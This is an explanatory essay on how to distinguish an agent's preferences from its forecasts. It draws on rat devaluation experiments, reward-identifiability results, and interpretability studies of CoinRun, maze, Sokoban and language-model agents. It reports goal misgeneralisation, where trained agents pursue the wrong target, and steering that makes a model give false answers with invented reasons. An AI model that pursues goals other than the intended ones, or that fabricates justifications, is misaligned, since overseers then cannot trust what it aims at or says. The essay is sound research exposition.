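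*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a form of devaluation that Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then gave some of the rats injections that made them ill after they ate the pellets, while the other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats were returned to the lever, those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

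No pellets arrived during this final test. If they had, the rats could have stopped pressing because each press now brought something nasty. Without pellets, the rats had to combine their existing knowledge that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

The equivalent test for the agent in the room would be to show it open doors that give no reward, in a room without a lever, then return it to the lever and record its first choices. An agent that knows that pressing opens the door, and that open doors are now worthless, has no reason to press, while one that has only stored a value of 0.9 for pressing will keep doing it. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that researchers have modelled goal-directed control as *model-based* control, which works out the consequences of actions, and habit as *model-free* control, which relies on stored values.

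Devaluation also affects the number we found. A preference prior should fall to 0.5 once the agent is indifferent between open and shut doors. But if the agent stops pressing, its accurate forecast will also fall, to 0.1. So we should either keep the rate of pressing at 95% or ask what would happen after a press. A forecast would then stay at 0.86 with the first method or 0.9 with the second, whatever an open door is worth. The on-policy value estimate should fall to 0, because it depends on both the forecast and the reward.

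An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may once have had a goal. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that animals and people respond to devaluation after moderate training but become insensitive to it after extensive training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had worked for than after access to a different flavour.

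The animal may also not have realised that the outcome is worse. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Immediately afterwards, half the rats had an injection that made them ill. The others had it six hours later, which earlier work had found was too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but they did not perform the first action less. When the sugar water returned, they soon cut back on both.

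In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on what an animal has learned by tasting the outcome, while a more direct process influences the action closest to the reward. We should also first check in artificial agents that the new value has reached the part that chooses actions.

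### Making the action unnecessary

In a typical contingency degradation experiment, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal first learns to press a lever for food and then receives the food whether or not it presses. It usually starts to press less. The standard measure of contingency, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses, is

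$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

For the door, $\Delta P = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If we make the door open 90% of the time without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. An accurate forecast rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.90, but an agent that pressed only to open the door no longer has a reason to press. The forecast and the motive for pressing change in opposite directions, so they are easy to tell apart. Cutting the cable also brings $\Delta P$ to 0, but the forecast falls too, to 0.10.

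Pressing carries no penalty in this room, so an agent may keep pressing even when it has no reason to. The test therefore needs a small penalty for each press or something better to do. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulated an agent that could press a lever for a 50% chance of a reward of 1, or choose "leisure" for a guaranteed 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards. In one version, leisure still gave 0.1. In another, called *omission*, leisure gave 1.1 half the time, so pressing meant missing the chance of that reward. The researchers then measured how often the agent still pressed after 750 trials under the new rules.

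The version in which leisure still gave a reward of 0.1 is called contingency degradation, but it is more like cutting the cable so that pressing does nothing than like giving food whether or not the agent presses. An agent with only stored action values could learn to stop pressing because it no longer brings a reward, so the result wouldn't show that the agent understood the causal link.

People's behaviour can also fail to reflect what they know. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes a study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew how their actions related to outcomes as well as other people did. But when an action had a weaker effect on the outcome, they performed it more often than other people. If we looked only at their actions, we might wrongly conclude that their forecasts were faulty.

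Devaluation and contingency degradation tests can also give conflicting results. Rats with damage to hippocampal structures may ignore a change in contingency but still respond to devaluation, so it is risky to treat one failed test as proof that an animal or agent has no goal.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes combining several tests to tell weak goal-directed control from excessive habit in AI agents. If the cause is excessive habit, the agent should ignore changes in value only after long training, it should still know what each action leads to, and disabling the pathway from cues to responses should restore its sensitivity to those changes. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, the length of training should make little difference, the agent should have poor knowledge of what its actions lead to, and disabling the pathway shouldn't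 restore its sensitivity. The paper warns that behaviour alone might not distinguish these explanations, because written accounts of habits already describe the expected pattern. Disabling the pathway would help distinguish them, but only in an agent whose habits and goal-directed control occupy separate parts.

### Why forcing one action isn't enough

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ predicts what follows an action the agent wouldn't choose, but only on the assumption that the agent returns to its usual policy straight afterwards, which limits its use in the bolted-lever test.

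With only one chance to press, this makes no difference. Suppose instead that the agent gets a second try if the door stays shut, with no discounting. Left to itself, the 95% agent opens the door with probability $0.86 + 0.14 \times 0.86 = 0.9804$. If we stop it from pressing on the first try only, the probability is

$$Q^\pi(\text{first try}, \text{not press}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.874.$$

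When the agent can't press the lever on the first try, 0.874 is still an accurate estimate of the probability that the door will open, because the agent will probably press on the second try. If we bolt the lever for both tries, that probability is only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. To learn this figure from experience, the critic would have to train on rounds in which the lever stays bolted throughout.

Zhu and colleagues deal with a similar problem in planning. An action may look better than a reference policy on the assumption that the reference policy takes over afterwards, but an agent that makes a new plan at every step won't hand back control. They use an identity that adds up the one-step differences between two policies. For a new policy $\nu$ and the original policy $\pi$, with expected returns $J(\nu)$ and $J(\pi)$,

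$$J(\nu) - J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \nu}\Big[\sum_a \nu(a \mid s_t)\,Q^\pi(s_t,a) - V^\pi(s_t)\Big].$$

The average is over the states that the agent reaches under the *new* policy. If $\nu$ never presses, the first try contributes $0.874 - 0.9804 = -0.1064$. The agent reaches the second try in 90% of rounds, so that try contributes $0.9 \times (0.1 - 0.86) = -0.684$. The total is −0.7904, and $0.9804 - 0.7904 = 0.19$, the correct figure for a lever that stays bolted. So we can calculate the effect of lasting prevention from ordinary action values, as long as they are accurate in every state that prevention leads to.

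### Subtracting the forecast

A value estimate combines immediate reward with a forecast of later reward. If we know the forecast, we can subtract it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')].$$

This just rearranges the *Bellman equation*, which defines an action's value as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Suppose a hall leads to the lever, walking down it takes one step and pays nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of standing at the lever is still 0.86, because the reward arrives in the same step as the press. Walking down the hall is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774$, and subtraction gives

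$$0.774 - 0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774 - 0.774 = 0.$$

The hall's value comes entirely from a forecast of the agent's later behaviour. At the lever, the round ends after the agent's choice, so there is no such forecast to subtract. The expected reward there is 0.9 for pressing and 0.1 for not pressing.

Both values must be for the same policy. If we subtracted the value for an agent that presses half the time, we would get $0.774 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.324$ and wrongly conclude that the agent gets a reward for walking down the hall. The error is the policy effect of 0.36 multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9.

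The values must also be up to date. If the reward for an open door drops to 0.5, the value at the lever should fall to 0.43. A critic that uses temporal-difference learning updates its estimate for the lever first, because the estimate for the hall depends on it. If we subtracted before the hall's estimate had changed, we would get $0.774 - 0.9 \times 0.43 = 0.387$, another reward that doesn't exist.

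Even perfect values don't fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that $Q^\pi$ determines only the expected reward for each action in each state, not how that reward depends on what happens next. For example, suppose the agent gets nothing for an open door, but a shut door pays 9 after a press and 1/9 otherwise. The action values are

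$$0.1 \times 9 = 0.9, \qquad 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.1.$$

These are the same as before, although this agent gets a reward only when the door stays shut.

We can rule this out if we assume that the reward depends only on the door, not on the agent's action. Let $x$ be the reward for an open door and $y$ the reward for a shut one. Then $0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9$ and $0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1$, so $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. If the agent always presses, its critic has no data to support the second equation, and the first alone also allows $x = 0$ and $y = 9$.

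### Different rewards, same behaviour

Subtraction recovers the reward that trained the critic, which may include more than the outcome its designers care about. Designers often add small rewards for progress, a technique called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) how to do this without changing which policy is best. They give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and change the reward to

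$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The best policy stays the same whatever the potentials are. Unless we know more about the environment, rescaling the reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve that policy.

Suppose the lever has a potential of 0.86, and the hall and the end of the round have a potential of 0. Walking down the hall now gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774$. At the lever, an open door gives a reward of $1 - 0.86 = 0.14$ and a shut one gives −0.86, which average to 0 for the 95% agent. The value of walking down the hall is still 0.774, but subtracting the immediate reward now leaves 0, so none of that value is a forecast. Pressing is still better than not pressing by 0.8, so the agent has the same reason to press as before.

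Behaviour alone may not separate a preference from a forecast, because a shaping reward can have the same effect as an optimistic starting estimate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad range of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A learner with an extra reward for approaching the lever can therefore act just like one that only overestimates the value of approaching it. Someone who could read their value estimates could still tell them apart, because the estimates start out different and change by the same amounts.

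Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every candidate reward would lead to the same result in the intended use. The original and shaped rewards can be treated as equivalent for predicting which policy is best, but not for determining whether the agent values walking down the hall for its own sake.

Changing the environment resolves other ambiguities. The stiff handle, for example, distinguishes a reward for open doors from a reward for squeaks. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks narrows down the possible rewards.

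### One policy, many explanations

All of this assumes we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

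An agent that always presses a lever that opens a door may want the door open and choose the best action, or want it shut and choose the worst. It may also want nothing, or want only to press the lever. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help. If the door opened with a handle instead, an agent that wanted it shut and always chose the worst action would turn the handle, just as an agent that wanted it open and chose the best action would.

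Preferring the simplest explanation can't tell an agent's goal from its opposite. Once we can describe the policy, it takes very little extra to add "and it wants nothing" or "and it wants to do exactly this", and reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person would be much more complicated. It would have to include, for instance, exactly how far irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

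This argument may prove too much. A law that lists every event would "explain" the whole history of the universe, but we don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Even a complicated account of a person, as a sensible one is, could be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour if it describes how the behaviour really comes about. That seems a fair objection to the claim that the sensible account must be more complex than its rivals, but it doesn't help with the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the original and predicts exactly the same behaviour.

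If we look inside the agent and see that it calculates 0.9 for pressing and 0.1 for not pressing, then takes the action with the higher number, we can reject the idea that it presses regardless of its estimates. We could still describe this calculation as choosing the lower of −0.9 and −0.1, but we can settle this by agreeing to call an outcome preferred if the agent's choices favour it because of how the agent ranks it.

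The parts of a network aren't labelled, though, so we also need an assumption about which states are forecasts and which are preferences. We can reasonably assume that experience changes forecasts more readily than preferences. We rely on this assumption in the bolted-lever test when we classify a number that falls from 0.86 to 0.10 as a forecast. The test would give the wrong answer for an agent whose preferences changed just as quickly.

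## What have tests on trained networks shown about value and pursuit?

The designers of an actor-critic agent know which output is meant to be the forecast, even though the parts of a network aren't labelled. They can therefore put the agent in new circumstances and check whether it still pursues what its critic assigns high value to. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and found that what the agent pursued differed from what its critic valued.

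### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the round. A program generates each level, so layouts vary, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. The agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so it didn't ignore the coin altogether. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

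The agent had learned with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Next, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical round, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the agent had been seeking the states its critic valued most, it would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

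So the value output did not steer the deployed agent. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) explain that a single network outputs both the next action and a value estimate, and that the agent doesn't use the estimate to choose the action. The value output matters during training, when PPO judges actions partly by the estimates. After training, we could remove the value output and the agent would behave the same.

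The permeable wall also separated two possible goals for the actor, heading right and heading for the wall, which had looked identical in training, much as the stiff handle separates wanting an open door from wanting a squeak. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's goal was to move right. A simple habit of pressing "right" would explain what the actor did beyond the wall equally well, but it wouldn't get the actor past obstacles in unfamiliar levels.

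One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation counts a policy as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable on the assumption that it pursues some reward than on the assumption that it follows an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this definition, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

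Other researchers have looked for simpler checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores trained policies on a reward that wasn't used in training. For example, a mouse earns 1 the first time it reaches the corner where the cheese used to be. The scores suggest that policies that miss the cheese can still pursue the corner, so incompetence doesn't explain their failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in over 100 different ways and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, aiming to predict an agent's behaviour from its training. Both methods examine what an agent pursues, which may differ from what its critic assigns high value to.

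### Two readings of the critic's high value

Langosco and colleagues say that the critic has its own mistaken objective, which is to be at the wall. On this reading, the critic's high value estimate is a preference for the wrong thing.

The same value could instead be a forecast that was accurate in training. Near the end of a training level, the agent had few hazards left and was about to receive a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.999, a certain reward of 10 is worth about 9.05 from a hundred steps away and 9.99 from one step away, so an accurate estimate should rise as the agent approaches the wall. Every training level ended with a coin, so the critic couldn't have learned from training that the coin mattered. At a wall with no coin, its high value would be out of date, like a forecast of 0.86 for the door just after someone bolts the lever.

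The evidence seems to favour reading the critic's output as a forecast. Training moved that output towards the returns the agent received, and in the deployed agent it ranked states without guiding any action. To test this directly, we could keep the policy fixed and continue training the critic in levels with moved coins. If the output is a forecast, it would fall towards 0 at an empty wall and rise where the agent was about to run into a coin. The permeable-wall experiment couldn't show this because the critic wasn't learning during it.

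A bad forecast can still affect what an agent learns to pursue. If PPO training resumed with the coins in new places, it would at first reinforce actions that led to states the critic overvalued, including the wall.

Another of their experiments can be read in the same two ways. An agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was nearly always useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It may have come to prefer keys for their own sake, or it may have kept an estimate of their usefulness that no longer applied.

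### Doubts about the interpretability evidence

The first attempts to find out what the CoinRun critic valued used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to an output. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had applied it to an earlier CoinRun agent, and the coin appeared to raise that critic's value. At one point the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for one step, but the agent's behaviour didn't change.

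jbkjr and Langosco ran the same published model in levels with moved coins, and it too ran past them. In these levels, attribution generally no longer gave the coin any credit for raising the value. Several of the features they found responded to coins, but only in combination with other things, such as buzzsaws. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the evidence from inside the network. The model had trained on the original version of CoinRun, and the test levels came from a slightly different version, so the coin's position was not the only change. The researchers had also used the test levels both to select the important features and to measure their effects, so a coin feature that still had a weak effect might have been missed during selection. And if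 coins did contribute less to the value, the network might have failed to detect them, or detected them but given them less weight. Another reader asked whether a graph of the critic's value during a single round would look the same over several rounds.

The later comparison of 950 images avoids some of these objections because it measures the value directly and doesn't depend on selecting features. It still can't show whether the critic failed to detect the misplaced coin or detected it but gave it no weight.

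Hilton and colleagues ran a stronger test of their interpretation by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The blindness was only partial, since making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%. The results show that the feature they had identified helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, but they don't show what the agent was trying to reach.

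### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used this kind of editing to look for a goal in one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The agent was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model given three distances in each maze was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout.

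In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels seemed to track the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations, though not to every part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of their edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

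Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but "goal" can mean either the place an agent is heading for or the thing it wants, and the edits change only the place. A mouse that wants cheese will go to the wrong place if it has a false belief about where the cheese is. The channels may contain such a belief about location, while the attraction to cheese comes from somewhere else in the network. Some of the results fit this well. When the researchers copied in activity from a maze with cheese far from the usual corner, the mouse ignored that location, just as it often ignored real cheese there.

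### When a forecast is also a plan

A prediction about an agent's own actions is harder to classify. Suppose a state inside the 95% agent gives a press a probability of 0.95, and the passive network, which only watches, contains the same number. In the network the number can only be a forecast, but in the agent it may also be a plan, meaning a state that helps bring about the action it predicts. A plan that the agent carries out is accurate, as is a goal that it fulfils, so we can't tell whether the number is a plan by checking its accuracy. We have to change it. Lowering it in the passive network will not affect how often the agent presses, but lowering it in the agent should make the agent press less if the number was a plan.

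Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The agent had no explicit world model and learned from 250 million steps of play.

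The researchers trained simple probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They took the correct answers from the agent's later moves, so the probes were decoding forecasts of its behaviour. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given only the visible board. The decoded moves formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

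To test whether these forecasts were plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the appropriate probe direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with directions from untrained probes.

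| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent go the other way. Their success also varied a great deal from one random probe to another. But the trained probes did much better in every case, so the decoded moves were more than a record of what the agent was about to do anyway. (Arghal and colleagues also decoded multi-step plans from their language model, but we saw that editing a single layer there didn't change its actions.)

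An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level by pushing every box onto a target. The successful edits changed how the agent reached the solution, but not whatever made it seek one. The cause could be a preference for solved puzzles, or a set of search routines that training had shaped because they led to reward. The experiment is strong evidence of planning, but it does not show which explanation is right.

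### Value signals in language models

Researchers have also found numbers resembling values in language models. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B learn from rewards in its prompt as it played a game with two choices in a row and a reward after the second. Using a method that separates a network's activity into simpler features, they found one whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, the gap between an old value estimate and its updated target. The model played worse when they switched this feature off. Switching off an unrelated feature didn't make its play less like a reinforcement learner's.

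This shows that the feature helps the model learn from rewards, but similar features appear when the model has no reward of its own. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of other agents in a grid, and some of its features tracked those agents' action values. Switching off four features related to the agents' temporal-difference errors made its predictions worse. In a third task, the model predicted a sequence of random steps around a network of points, with no rewards, and some features again resembled temporal-difference errors. A model can evidently use such quantities to forecast what others will do, so finding them doesn't show that the model wants the outcomes with high values.

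In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a model's estimate of its own success. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, so the probe's target was an on-policy value. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's neurons as with all of them. They call this small subset *value neurons*.

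When the researchers silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Silencing random neurons left the average at 74.6%. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, performance hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

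These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but that doesn't show that they encode a preference for correct answers, since a model that can't reason will give fewer correct answers whatever it prefers. A better test would be to raise the estimate for one line of reasoning and see whether the model chose it more often. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, because a different probe might select different neurons and because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. The forecasts were also fairly weak. Those made before the model began its answer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a forecast based only on the question's length.

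The researchers trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the chance of success, then generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest score. This raised average accuracy to 72.3%, from 66.1% when they picked a candidate at random. But the researchers' search procedure chose the paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this signal on its own to choose what to write.

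### Steering what a language model chooses

Some experiments have changed a value-like signal directly and measured the effect on the model's choices. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked a Qwen model whether it supported each of 175 statements about values. They found a direction in its internal activity that predicted its answers with a correlation of 0.89. Adding some of this direction to the model's activity, which is called *steering*, shifted its choices between words such as "positive" and "negative" but had no significant effect on its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

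When the model judged simple claims about alphabetical order, the same direction was also almost perfectly aligned with one that separated true claims from false ones. Steering could make the model give a false answer and invent a reason for it, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h".

If "the door opens" scored high along this direction in this model, we couldn't tell whether the score reflected a preference for that outcome or a belief that the statement was true. The direction may just represent agreement, which fits both. The results also don't show that the model is prone to wishful thinking. The researchers altered the signal themselves, and a shared direction doesn't prove that the model's preferences distort its beliefs in ordinary use.

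Of these studies, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a preference. The researchers repeatedly offered two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a choice between two tasks. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' internal activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

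They then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other. At the strongest setting, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. On Qwen, the methods they tried produced no comparable change, even though the probe predicted its choices better.

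One experiment counts against the simplest version of the idea that the direction is only a forecast of what the model will choose. Researchers gave Gemma text in which it had already begun to carry out either a harmful or a harmless request, and measured the probe's score at that point. The harmful text scored 4.52 lower than the harmless text, even though it was already part of the model's own turn. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful text scored 1.15 higher. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes text didn't show this reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

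A forecast of what the character would *usually* do could still produce this pattern. The direction also separated true statements from false ones in both models, as the work of Lu and colleagues would suggest. Because the probe learned from choices that the model then carried out, the task the model preferred was nearly always the one it could expect to do. To separate preference from forecast, an experimenter could tell the model that its task will be chosen at random, with a 90% chance of the one it normally avoids. The direction should then favour the likelier task if it represents a forecast, and the other task if it represents a preference.
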